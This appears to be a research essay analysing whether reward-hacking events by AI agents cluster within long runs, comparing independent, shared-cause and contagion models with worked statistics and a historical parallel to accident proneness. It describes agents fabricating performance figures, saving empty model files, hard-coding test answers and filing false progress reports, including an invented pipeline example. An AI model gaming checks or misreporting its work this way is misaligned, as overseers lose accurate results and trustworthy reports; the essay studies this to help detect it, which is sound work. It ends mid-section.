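# Clustering of gaming events within a single long AI agent run

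## Gaming events in a long agent run, and the assumption that they are independent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by writing commands. A program executes each command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next one. The model continues until it finishes the task or runs out of time. Agents sometimes game a task by meeting its checkable goal while defeating the purpose behind that goal. These gaming events cluster when they fall in fewer runs, or closer together within a run, than they would if they were independent. How strongly they cluster, and why, affects how much gaming to expect from an agent that works unattended for days and how much to infer from catching it once.

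### What counts as one event

A gaming event is an action in which an agent meets the literal or measured goal but defeats its purpose. It is also called a "reward hack" or a "shortcut". The term "reward hack" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximise a numerical reward.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a typical case. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning pipeline in five steps: preprocess the data, select features, split the data, train a model, and evaluate it. A script would then check for a report containing three performance figures and a file holding the trained model. The agent opened the script and worked out that it never loaded the model file. It made up three plausible figures, saved an empty file under the model's name, and passed every automated check. In its written reasoning, the agent described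 this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

The run, or trajectory, consists of all the agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task, from first reading the instructions to making its submission. An opportunity is a point in the run at which a gaming event is possible. Here the agent had one because it could satisfy the checker without training anything. An exploit episode is a single gaming attempt, including all its steps, and is counted once. The invented figures and the empty file belong to the same episode. Scoring them separately would record two events moments apart, and across a few hundred runs this double counting alone would make gaming look tightly clustered.

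Counting too coarsely causes the opposite problem. Thaman's exploit rate is the share of runs with at least one exploit, so a run with six exploits counts the same as a run with one. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on tasks limited to 15 minutes each. These rates are useful for comparing models, but not for determining whether exploits occurred singly or in clusters.

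### Runs that last for days

Fifteen minutes is short compared with the work that agents now do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of that work with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and had become harder to measure. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a long one shows that agents can do work that would take a person a long time, but not how long the agents themselves take.

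There is better evidence for elapsed time. In August 2026, agents running a Claude model took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output by Anthropic's account. The day-by-day record in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* begins in the early hours of August 7 and shows the theorem proved on August 17. Humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and wrote none of the mathematics. However, dozens of agents worked in parallel, so the 11 days cover many agents' trajectories, and any one agent may not have worked from start to finish.

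The same goes for the repeat of the proof, which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent was the lead, and the software sent it 19 reminders of the time remaining during the work, so that agent, at least, seems to have been active for about a day.

The closest thing to one long run is the project described in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a cosmology solver that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Because the parts of such a solver depend on each other, Mishra-Sharma thought one agent working in sequence, with helpers as needed, would suit the job better than a large team. The agent kept a progress file as its memory between sessions. In a separate protein-design experiment, Anthropic gave models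 a single session of up to 48 hours to design against every target.

The solver project also gives an example of an opportunity for gaming in ordinary work. Claude's instructions were to match an established program to within 0.1% and to write and run its own tests against that program. For a while it tested at only one setting of the parameters, so code that was right at that setting and wrong everywhere else would have passed. Mishra-Sharma reports this as a gap in the tests and does not accuse the agent of exploiting it. A project of several days may contain many such gaps, but nobody has published a count.

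### The independent projection

The usual way to get from a single opportunity to a whole run is to multiply. Suppose the agent games with probability p at each opportunity, whatever it did before. It then passes up one opportunity with probability 1 − p, and passes up all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

- the chance of at least one gaming event in the run is 1 − (1 − p)^N
- the expected number of events is Np

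Take p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, round numbers chosen for illustration. The chance of a run with no gaming is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about 63% for at least one event. The expected count is exactly one. The chance of exactly k events follows from the binomial formula, which multiplies the number of ways to choose k opportunities out of N by p^k(1 − p)^(N − k):

| Gaming events in the run | Share of runs |
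|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% |

Even when p is small, a long run is likely to include at least one event. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one event passes 50% after 693 opportunities and reaches 99% at around 4,600. Runs with many events should still be rare. Among 1,000 of these runs, about four should have five or more events, and finding forty would be strong evidence against the model.

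Averages add up whether or not events are linked, so an average chance of 0.001 per opportunity gives an average of one gaming event per run of 1,000 opportunities. The 63% chance that a run contains at least one event, however, depends on independence. If one run in ten contained ten events and the rest contained none, the average would still be one per run, but only 10% of runs would contain any gaming. Assuming independence would then overstate the share of affected runs by a factor of about six.

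### Where the habit comes from

The assumption of independence comes partly from the form of the data. A benchmark gives one exploit rate per model, measured on short tasks that each start afresh. Without more information, the only way to project that rate onto a long run is to multiply the chances of avoiding an exploit on each task. Thaman's rate for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.6%, which gives a 45% chance of at least one exploit over a hundred such tasks in a row. This calculation treats the agent as unchanged from the first task to the hundredth.

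The clearest precedent for this reasoning concerns failure rather than gaming. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analyzed METR researchers' data on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, where agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the chance of failing at the next moment after surviving so far is called the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has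 a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of subtasks, each with its own independent chance of failure, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This gives the same formula, (1 − p)^N, with N counting subtasks instead of opportunities.

The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, and Ord judged the difference from the prediction to be within the noise. An exponential curve with one parameter also fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Ord called the results suggestive, asked for a formal statistical comparison, and offered the constant hazard as a baseline for detecting departures from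 it.

Results from humans who had attempted the same tasks already showed one departure from a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the curve pools people of different ability, and a pooled curve falls more slowly than an exponential even when each person has a constant hazard.

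Measuring the rate of gaming per unit of time is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the risk per human minute were constant, the longer tasks would be much harder. Human minutes are therefore an uneven measure of risk even for failure, and there is even less reason to expect opportunities to game to arrive at a steady rate per hour. It is safer to measure the rate per opportunity and count the opportunities separately.

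Independence was still a reasonable first assumption for gaming. It needs only one number, which benchmarks supply, and its predictions are definite enough to be proved wrong. But Ord's model can't support the second half of the assumption, because it covers only the time until the first failure, which ends the attempt. A gaming event usually doesn't end the run. The agent that saved an empty model file, for example, could have gone on to other work. Even if Ord's account carried over fully to gaming, it would support only a constant first-event hazard, meaning the chance of gaming at an opportunity when none has yet occurred in the run. It would leave the chance of a second event unknown. Success figures can also include undetected gaming. Thaman notes that METR's original time-horizon study had no instruments for detecting exploits, so an agent that gamed a task would have received a higher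 score.

### Two ways for independence to fail

Runs may differ in how likely the agent is to game. In one run, the agent games repeatedly because it started with a hopeless plan or a task that has no honest solution within reach, while another run goes smoothly and has no gaming. Stretches within a run can differ in the same way. Under this shared-cause model, gaming events cluster because they share circumstances, and no event causes another. Thaman has some evidence that circumstances matter, since models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks gamed more on harder variants.

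The other possibility is the contagion model, in which a gaming event itself raises the chance of later ones in the same run. An agent that would otherwise have stayed honest may game again because it did so once. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

Someone supervising a long run has to act on one of these assumptions. Suppose the agent games at the 200th of 1,000 opportunities, the supervisor notices and repairs the damage, and p is 0.001 as before. If events are independent, the chance of another event in the remaining 800 opportunities is 55%, the same as if the first had never happened. Starting over would then be a mistake, because a fresh run would face all 1,000 opportunities again, with a 63% chance of gaming, and the work already done would be lost.

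If runs differ, the event is evidence about this run, and the rest of the run is probably worse than 55%. A restart then helps if it changes the cause, such as an early choice of plan. If the cause is a test that no honest solution can pass, the next run will include the same test, so the supervisor has to repair the task. Erasing the shortcut from the agent's history would not help in either case.

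If gaming is contagious, meaning that one episode makes later ones more likely, the supervisor can erase the episode by returning the agent to its state just before the 200th opportunity. The agent keeps everything it did up to then and continues without the episode in its record.

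## Three models of how gaming events are spaced, and why counts cannot always tell them apart

A string of N ones and zeros can represent a run with N opportunities to game, with a 1 wherever the agent games and a 0 wherever it does not. A model of gaming assigns a probability to every possible string. The independent model has one parameter, p, the chance of gaming at any one opportunity. Under this model, events are 1/p opportunities apart on average, and knowing where one occurred does not help predict the next.

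Runs of 1,000 opportunities with an average gaming rate of 1% have an average of ten gaming events each. If the events are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%. A shared cause or contagion can make that chance much lower without changing the average number of events.

### When runs differ

Under the shared-cause model, p differs from run to run, and the opportunities within each run are independent. Statisticians often describe the spread of p with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1). The average p is a/(a + b). For a given average, p is nearly the same in every run when a + b is large, and close to 0 or 1 in most runs when a + b is small. The number of events per run then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

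With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average p is 1%, but few runs have a p close to that. Half the runs have a p below one in 10,000, and about 6% have a p above 5%. Any two opportunities in the same run have a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1), here 1/11, whether they are adjacent or 900 steps apart, because the correlation comes only from being in the same run.

When runs have two or more opportunities and the average rate is held fixed, variation between runs lowers the chance that a run contains any gaming. A run with chance p of gaming at each opportunity has no gaming in N opportunities with probability (1 − p)^N. For N of at least 2, this function is convex, meaning it curves upward when plotted against p. Its average across runs is therefore higher than its value at the average p, unless every run has the same p (Jensen's inequality). For example, suppose each run has two opportunities, and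 half the runs have p = 0 while half have p = 0.2. The share of runs without gaming is the average of 1 and 0.64, which is 0.82. If every run had p = 0.1, it would be 0.81.

Since the average number of events has not changed, the affected runs must contain more of them. If μ is the average of p, the variance of the count is

Nμ(1 − μ) + N(N − 1)Var(p).

The independent model has only the first part of the variance. The second part grows with the square of the run's length, so differences between runs account for more of the variance as runs get longer. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the standard deviation over 1,000 opportunities is about 30 events, compared with 3 under independence.

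Jensen's inequality can be used again to show that extreme runs are more common, which a larger variance alone does not prove. For a run with chance p and any threshold k, the expected number of events beyond the k-th is a convex function of p. (Its second derivative is N(N − 1) times the chance of exactly k − 1 events in N − 2 opportunities, which cannot be negative.) Variation in p therefore can't reduce the average number of events beyond any threshold, and generally increases it, which is what a fatter tail means here.

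The cause can also be present for only part of a run. An agent might spend three hours on a module with weak tests and then move on to one with good tests. Gaming events would cluster in those three hours even though none of them caused another. The usual model has a hidden state that switches between "prone" and "safe" at random times, whether or not the agent has gamed.

### When one event leads to another

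The simplest contagion model looks back a single step. The agent games with probability α if its previous step was honest and with probability β if it gamed. Contagion means that β is larger than α. Let π be the long-run share of steps at which the agent games. Those steps follow either a gamed step or an honest one, so π = πβ + (1 − π)α, which gives

π = α/(α + 1 − β).

The correlation between neighbouring steps is β − α, and between steps k apart it is (β − α)^k, which fades quickly unless β is close to 1. A streak of gaming lasts 1/(1 − β) steps on average, or ten steps when β is 90%. If each command is scored separately, an exploit that takes ten commands would therefore produce a high β even if no episode led to another.

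Suppose the long-run rate stays at 1% and β is 10%. Then α has to be 0.91%, and the chance of at least one event in 1,000 opportunities is 99.989%, almost the same as under independence. With β at 90%, α has to drop to 0.10%, and the chance of at least one event falls to 64%. Contagion therefore increases the number of clean runs substantially only when it produces long streaks.

Keeping α constant instead of the average gives a different answer. β has no effect until an agent has gamed once, so an agent that starts clean passes up every opportunity with probability (1 − α)^N. If α is 1%, raising β from 1% to 90% increases the expected number of events from 10 to about 90, but the chance of at least one stays at 99.996%.

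A Hawkes process models the same kind of contagion in continuous time. Events arrive at a background rate m. Each event also raises the rate by an amount that decays over time, directly triggering n more events on average, which can trigger others. If n is below 1, each background event starts a cluster averaging 1/(1 − n) events, and the long-run rate is m/(1 − n). With n = 0.5, half of all events would be responses to earlier ones. The chance of no event in time T is e^(−mT), which again does not depend on the contagion.

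In both of these models, the agent can simply return to honest work. But some shortcuts have lasting consequences, such as a faked result on which the agent bases the rest of its work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model such errors as a three-state chain. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

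They illustrate the chain with invented values, q = 3% and b = 5%. With no recovery (r = 0), about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. With r = 25%, about 60% do. Halving q to 1.5% while keeping r at zero raises survival only to about 31%, so in this example catching errors helps more than halving their rate. Real agents may have a different r. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, no response to a problem completely removed the faulty state, but that sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded.

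For gaming, the contaminated state can represent either contagion or a shared cause. It represents contagion if the first shortcut puts the agent in that state and it games more often as a result, and a shared cause if a muddled plan puts the agent there and leads to the shortcuts that follow.

### Whether correlated errors make failure likelier

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, seem to contradict the result from Jensen's inequality. They argue that when errors at different steps are positively correlated, failure on a multi-step task becomes "exponentially worse than the independent case". Their derivation gives each of T steps a failure probability ε, and gives any two steps a covariance of ρε². The variance of the number of failed steps is then

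Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε².

This part is correct, and it has the same form as the variance for a shared cause. The paper then infers that the chance of every step succeeding is at most exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2), which is lower than the value for independent steps.

The inference fails because a larger variance can come from more runs with no failures as well as from more runs with many. Suppose a run has two steps that each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. Both succeed in 90% of runs, compared with 81% under independence, but the bound allows at most 75%. For the beta mixture with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the bound puts the share of runs with no failures over 1,000 steps below 10^−199, but the true share is 63%. Khanal and colleagues also state the result as a failure probability that grows at least in proportion to ε·e^(ρT), which cannot hold as T grows because the probability would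 eventually exceed 1.

Positive correlation between pairs of steps makes clean runs more common in every shared-cause model where p varies from run to run, and in the two-state chain whenever β exceeds α. Other models with three or more steps can be exceptions.

The formula from Khanal and colleagues rests on the reasonable intuition that a confused agent tends to stay confused, but the intuition holds a different quantity fixed. It fixes the chance that an agent still on track makes a first error, and then has that error make others more likely. This contagion raises the total number of errors without changing the chance of an error-free run. Whether more tasks fail depends on how many errors a task can tolerate. Contagion makes no difference if a single error is fatal, and it lowers the success rate if the agent could have repaired one mistake but not ten.

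Their data come from 23,392 attempts by ten open-weight models at 396 tasks. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. To test for correlated errors, they compared success on longer tasks with the rate expected if errors were independent. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a 33% success rate for the model Qwen3 30B and observed 22%.

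The same comparison across all ten models gives mixed results. On long tasks, two models fall below the prediction and eight are above it, but on medium tasks, treated as two short tasks, six fall below. Where success drops faster than predicted, the reason may be that longer tasks have harder steps. Average scores (with credit for partial completion) fell by half between the shortest and longest software tasks, but barely changed in document processing. So the results don't establish that errors are correlated, and they could not make the bound hold in any case.

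### Pólya's urn

The mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya introduced an urn model of contagion in the 1920s. When the model is applied to gaming, the urn starts with 0.1 units of gaming and 9.9 units of honest behaviour. At each opportunity, one kind of behaviour is drawn at random, with probability proportional to its amount in the urn, and the urn then gains one unit of that kind.

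The first draw is gaming with probability 0.1/10, or 1%. After a gaming draw, the urn holds 1.1 units of gaming out of 11, so the next chance of gaming is 10%. After an honest first draw, it is 0.1/11, or 0.91%. These probabilities match those of the two-state chain with β at 10%, but the models diverge from the third draw. In the chain, one honest step cancels the effect of any earlier gaming. The urn keeps every unit added to it, so earlier gaming still affects later draws.

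A run of 1,000 honest draws has probability

(9.9/10) × (10.9/11) × (11.9/12) × … × (1008.9/1009) ≈ 0.63,

so the chance of any gaming is about 37%. The expected number of events is still ten. Before the second draw, for example, there is a 1% chance that the urn stands at 10% and a 99% chance that it stands at 0.91%, and the average of these is exactly 1%. The same balance holds at every later draw. Since 37% of runs contain all the events, an affected run has 27 on average.

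| Model, all with an average rate of 1% | Expected events in 1,000 opportunities | Chance of at least one | Variance, as a multiple of the independent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 99.996% | 1 |
| Two-state chain, β = 10% | 10 | 99.989% | 1.2 |
| Two-state chain, β = 90% | 10 | 64% | 19 |
| Pólya's urn | 10 | 37% | 92 |

The chain with β at 10% and the urn have the same correlation between neighbouring steps, 1/11, so a measurement that covers only consecutive steps would not distinguish them. Yet the chance of gaming at least once is 99.989% under the chain and 37% under the urn.

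The urn is a pure contagion model, in which all runs start out the same and each draw changes the probabilities of later draws. Yet the urn gives exactly the same probabilities as the beta mixture with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, in which no event affects any other.

To see this, take any string with k gaming steps and N − k honest ones. In the urn, the numerators for the gaming draws are a, a + 1, and so on up to a + k − 1, wherever in the string those draws fall. The numerators for the honest draws are b, b + 1, up to b + N − k − 1. The denominators are a + b, a + b + 1, up to a + b + N − 1. Multiplying everything together gives

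[a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] × [b(b + 1)…(b + N − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + N − 1)].

In the mixture, a run with chance p produces the same string with probability p^k(1 − p)^(N − k). Averaging that over the beta distribution gives the same expression. For the sequence gaming, honest, gaming, the urn gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × (1.1/12) = 0.000825. The mixture gives the same probability, since the average of p²(1 − p) is 0.001 − 0.000175 = 0.000825.

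A gaming event on the first draw raises the chance of another from 1% to 10% in both models, but for different reasons. The event adds a unit to the urn, whereas in the mixture p was high or low all along and the event is evidence that it is high. Both models produce the same frequencies, so an observer who only reads records could not tell them apart, however many runs were recorded. Bruno de Finetti proved a more general result in the 1930s: if a process can continue indefinitely and the order of events never affects a string's probability, the process is equivalent to a mixture of runs that each have a fixed p.

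Order does matter in the two-state chain, so records can distinguish the chain from a mixture in which each run keeps one p throughout. But a model without contagion can produce the same strings with the same probabilities as the chain. Suppose a hidden state turns on with probability α and off with probability 1 − β, and the agent games at every opportunity while it is on. No gaming event then causes another. Records can therefore rule out particular versions of the shared-cause model, but not every version in which the cause is active for only stretches of a run.

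The models do differ in what happens if someone edits the agent's history. Suppose the agent games at the first opportunity and a supervisor erases the event. If the urn model is correct and the urn's contents are in the history, the chance of gaming at the next opportunity falls from 10% back to 1%. If the mixture model is correct, the chance stays at 10%, because erasing the evidence does not change the run's p. After 990 honest opportunities, the chance is 0.01% under both models. Erasing that history would return it to 1% under the urn model but leave it unchanged under the mixture. The other way to tell the models apart is to measure the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues point out that errors don't fall on runs at random, so task difficulty may partly explain why one error tends to follow another.

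### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians met this problem when they studied factory accidents. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, wanted to know why some munitions workers had several accidents while most had none. They distinguished two ways the counts could depart from pure chance. An accident might change a worker's liability to further accidents, or workers might have differed in liability from the start. They thought both probably happened in practice.

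If every worker has the same constant risk, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is what the binomial becomes when opportunities are many and each carries a tiny risk. To represent workers who differ, Greenwood and Yule let the Poisson rate vary according to what is now called a gamma distribution. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution, the counterpart of the beta-binomial for events in continuous time. They tested both on some 650 women who had worked on 6-inch shells for five weeks:

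| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risk varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The same-risk model predicts too few women with no accidents and too few with three or more. The independent model would make the same error if gaming clustered. A model in which risk varies between women fits much better. But Greenwood and Yule also tried a rough formula in which one accident changes the chance of the next, and it fitted the same counts fairly well. They gave it little weight because they thought it lacked a sound theoretical basis. Their full solution for contagion, with a separate risk after each number of accidents, was too laborious to be much use.

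Varying risk was the easier model to work with, and it became known as accident proneness. An employer who believes in proneness will screen workers by their accident records. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, considered such screening for jobs like flying, where a person's first severe accident is often their last. They worked out how well minor accidents could predict severe ones if each person's rates for the two were proportional.

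In a 1943 paper, William Feller pointed out that the negative binomial arises from Pólya's contagion as well as from Greenwood and Yule's varying risks, so a good fit does not favor either explanation over the other. He called the first case true contagion and the second apparent contagion. The article *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes both constructions for events in continuous time, one as a limit of Eggenberger and Pólya's urns and the other as a Poisson process with a randomly chosen rate.

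Bates and Neyman took up the question in a sequel, *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (1952). In one model, drivers differed, there was no contagion, and experience had no effect. In the other, drivers were identical, and their risk depended on their past accidents and on how long they had been working. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalled that they had expected such opposite assumptions to produce very different distributions, so that accident records like those of London bus drivers could be used to decide between the models. The distributions are in fact the same. Neyman discussed the episode under the heading of "non-identifiability", meaning that one cannot tell from the data which mechanism produced them.

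The match between the Pólya process and proneness depends on the effect of experience. In the urn, each draw increases the total, so each added unit counts for less as time goes on. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled counts of illness, looked at a version of contagion without this effect, in which every event permanently adds the same amount to the rate. This version also gives a negative binomial for the count over a fixed period, but its average rate climbs over time while the average rate under proneness stays level, so comparing early and late periods can tell the two apart. The average rate of the Pólya process does not climb, and Rockhold and Kilpatrick could not distinguish it from proneness with their methods.

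The economist James Heckman made the same distinction for unemployment in 1981. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Losing a job may itself damage their prospects, which Heckman called state dependence, or their prospects may have been worse to begin with. Persistent, unmeasured differences between people can therefore make past unemployment appear to cause later unemployment, which is "spurious" state dependence. The same problem arises in an agent's run when the record omits the task's difficulty or an early choice of plan.

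### Why the average hazard falls

Differences between runs also make the first-event hazard fall over time. Suppose each run has its own p, which stays constant throughout the run. Runs with a high p tend to game early and leave the group that has not gamed yet, so the average p in that group falls even though no run's p has changed. In the beta mixture, the hazard after t honest opportunities is a/(a + b + t). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, it starts at 1% and falls to 0.1% after 90 opportunities and 0.01% after 990.

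The same pattern has turned up in data on agents' failures. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant hazard in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data using a Weibull distribution. Under this distribution, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's earlier model, and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1.

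Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model. Ord knew that a curve with an extra parameter would always fit at least as well, but found it convincing that all the estimates were significantly below 1. Most were near 0.6 and changed little from older models to newer ones, and progress came almost entirely from changes in λ. For humans, k was about 0.37.

With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 35% of the time on two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% that a constant hazard implies. It would do worse on very short tasks, reaching 99% success only when they last about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. These figures are not very reliable, because METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it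 seemed more plausible in advance, but accepted that the data could not show which model was right.

The data record whether agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths. They do not show the hazard declining during any single attempt, although Ord's title describes it that way. A Weibull curve with k below 1 can also be written as a mixture of constant-hazard curves with different rates. The same results could therefore come from agents whose hazard stays constant throughout each task, if the tasks differ in difficulty in ways that length does not capture.

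Pooled records of gaming would be just as ambiguous. If agents that did not game on their first day rarely gamed on their second, the reason might be that honest work made further honest work more likely, as in the urn. It might also be that the runs most likely to game had already done so on the first day, and so were not in this group.

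## How one shortcut could lead to another

Researchers may have to change an agent's history, code or tests to tell contagion from a shared cause. To choose a useful change, they need a specific account of how one shortcut could lead to another. Four accounts are plausible, but all are still hypotheses as explanations of gaming. An invented example shows how they differ.

An agent has three days to cut a company's nightly data pipeline from six hours to one without changing its output. On the first day it rewrites the step that removes duplicate sales records. The new code is fast but drops some genuine sales, so it fails a test that compares total revenue with a stored figure. The agent adds a line that returns the stored figure whenever the input is the test file. The test passes, and the agent marks the step as finished in its progress file. A dozen more steps remain, each with its own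 test.

### Contaminated context

The added line stays in the code, and the agent's reasoning about it may stay in its context, the text the model reads before each action. Language models tend to produce text consistent with what came before, so the line can become a precedent. When the currency-conversion test fails on the second day, the agent looks at how the existing code handles tests, finds the special case, and writes another like it.

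Coding agents rely heavily on existing code in ordinary work. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between two equally correct ways of writing something. Agents abandoned their usual choice in 359 of 360 trials when all the existing code did the opposite, although their instructions asked them to follow its conventions. Three examples in closely related files led agents to switch over 96% of the time, while three in files for a neighbouring feature did so only 4% of the time. If gaming spreads in this way, later shortcuts should appear soon after the agent reads the first one, and in similar parts of the pipeline. A written rule against special cases for test files might stop the spread, since written rules usually overrode precedent in the same study.

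Agents also copy bad precedents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote insecure code more often when similar code in the project was insecure. The agents often recognised the flaw when asked to review their work, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the copying. Existing flaws of a kind that could not arise in the new task made little difference. By analogy, one hard-coded figure should encourage more hard-coded figures, but have less effect on whether the agent invents a running time for its final report. The agents in these studies were following code they had not written, so a precedent does not need to be the agent's own to influence it.

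If the precedent is the cause, deleting every trace of it should bring the rate of gaming back down. Traces can remain in summaries, which agents on long tasks often use to replace old context. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes summaries of toxic text that passed a toxicity filter and still steered later agents toward toxic behaviour. Similarly, a note in the pipeline agent's progress file about "the usual handling of test inputs" could lead the agent to keep following the precedent after the original line is deleted.

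### Sunk commitments

By the second afternoon, the agent has tuned three later steps to the output of the faulty one. Fixing the fault on the first day would have taken an hour. Now the agent would also have to redo those three steps and admit that its progress report was false. When a check on regional totals reveals the missing sales, hard-coding another figure is easier than fixing the fault, but it adds another false result for later work to depend on.

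People in this position often persist partly because of what they have already put in. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, trace research on this "escalation of commitment" to the late 1970s and note that economists call similar tendencies the sunk-cost fallacy and lock-in. An agent may not share the bias, and the model they tested mostly cut its losses when it decided alone. But even without the bias, the pipeline agent has a reason to game again, because it would otherwise have to redo three steps. That work is still ahead, so an agent that ignored past effort would still take it into account.

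The agent's own report may also mislead it. If the agent starts a new session and reads that the duplicate-removal step is finished, it may search every other step for the missing sales. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that false reports can carry wrong assumptions into later steps or into another agent's work. Replanning may not help, because in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

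An agent may also keep to an invalid conclusion even after updating its understanding of the facts. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a case from an aviation-safety task and attributes it to commitments and expected rewards that had built up during the task, though one example cannot establish the motive.

On this account, the pressure to game again grows with the amount of work that depends on the false result. A false result that nothing else uses should have little effect. The agent might use any exploit that hides the problem, including one unlike the first. Repairing the false result and the work built on it would remove the pressure, but deleting only the record of the shortcut would leave most of it, because later steps would still depend on wrong data. *StateWise* (2026) gives some support for repair in a related setting, where replacing false entries in agents' memory with verified facts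 led the agents to act soundly again.

### Self-consistency

An agent's record may also affect the model's inference about what kind of agent it is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as a character that a language model simulates. The model learns many characters from human-written text, and further training favours some over others. On this account, the conversation so far is further evidence about which character the assistant is.

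The effect of one shortcut can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives 95% weight to a careful engineer, who hard-codes a figure 1% of the time when a test will not pass, and 5% weight to a corner-cutter, who does so half the time. At the first failing test, the chance of a shortcut is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%.

If the agent takes the shortcut, Bayes' rule raises the corner-cutter's weight to 0.025/0.0345, or 72%. The chance of a shortcut at the next failing test is then about 37%. If the agent had first handled ten failing tests honestly, the chance after the same shortcut would be about 1.1%. Self-consistency therefore predicts that a shortcut on the first day raises the chance of further shortcuts more than one on the third day of an otherwise honest run.

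An outside observer would make a similar calculation about a shared cause, but the observer's conclusion would not affect the run. A model that infers it is playing a corner-cutter starts to cut corners. If the model's uncertainty about the character's gaming rate followed a beta distribution, and it acted on the updated estimate each time, its behaviour would match Pólya's urn exactly.

A shortcut is evidence about the agent's character only if the agent took it without permission. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training. Models trained to write insecure code can become broadly misaligned, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. In the pipeline example, a manager might have requested the hard-coded figure as a temporary placeholder, or the file history might show that a colleague added it. In either case, the self-consistency explanation predicts little further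 gaming, while the contaminated-context explanation predicts about as much as if the agent had taken the shortcut without permission, because the same line is still there to copy.

A change of character could also affect other behaviour, so the agent might invent running times or overstate its results. It is uncertain how far this would go. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona produced by further training will be, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain what assistants do. The agent could also admit the shortcut and correct it, which would be evidence of an honest character.

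### Discovery

To hard-code the revenue figure, the agent first had to read the test and learn that the test always uses the same file. The agent can now use the same trick on any other test with this weakness.

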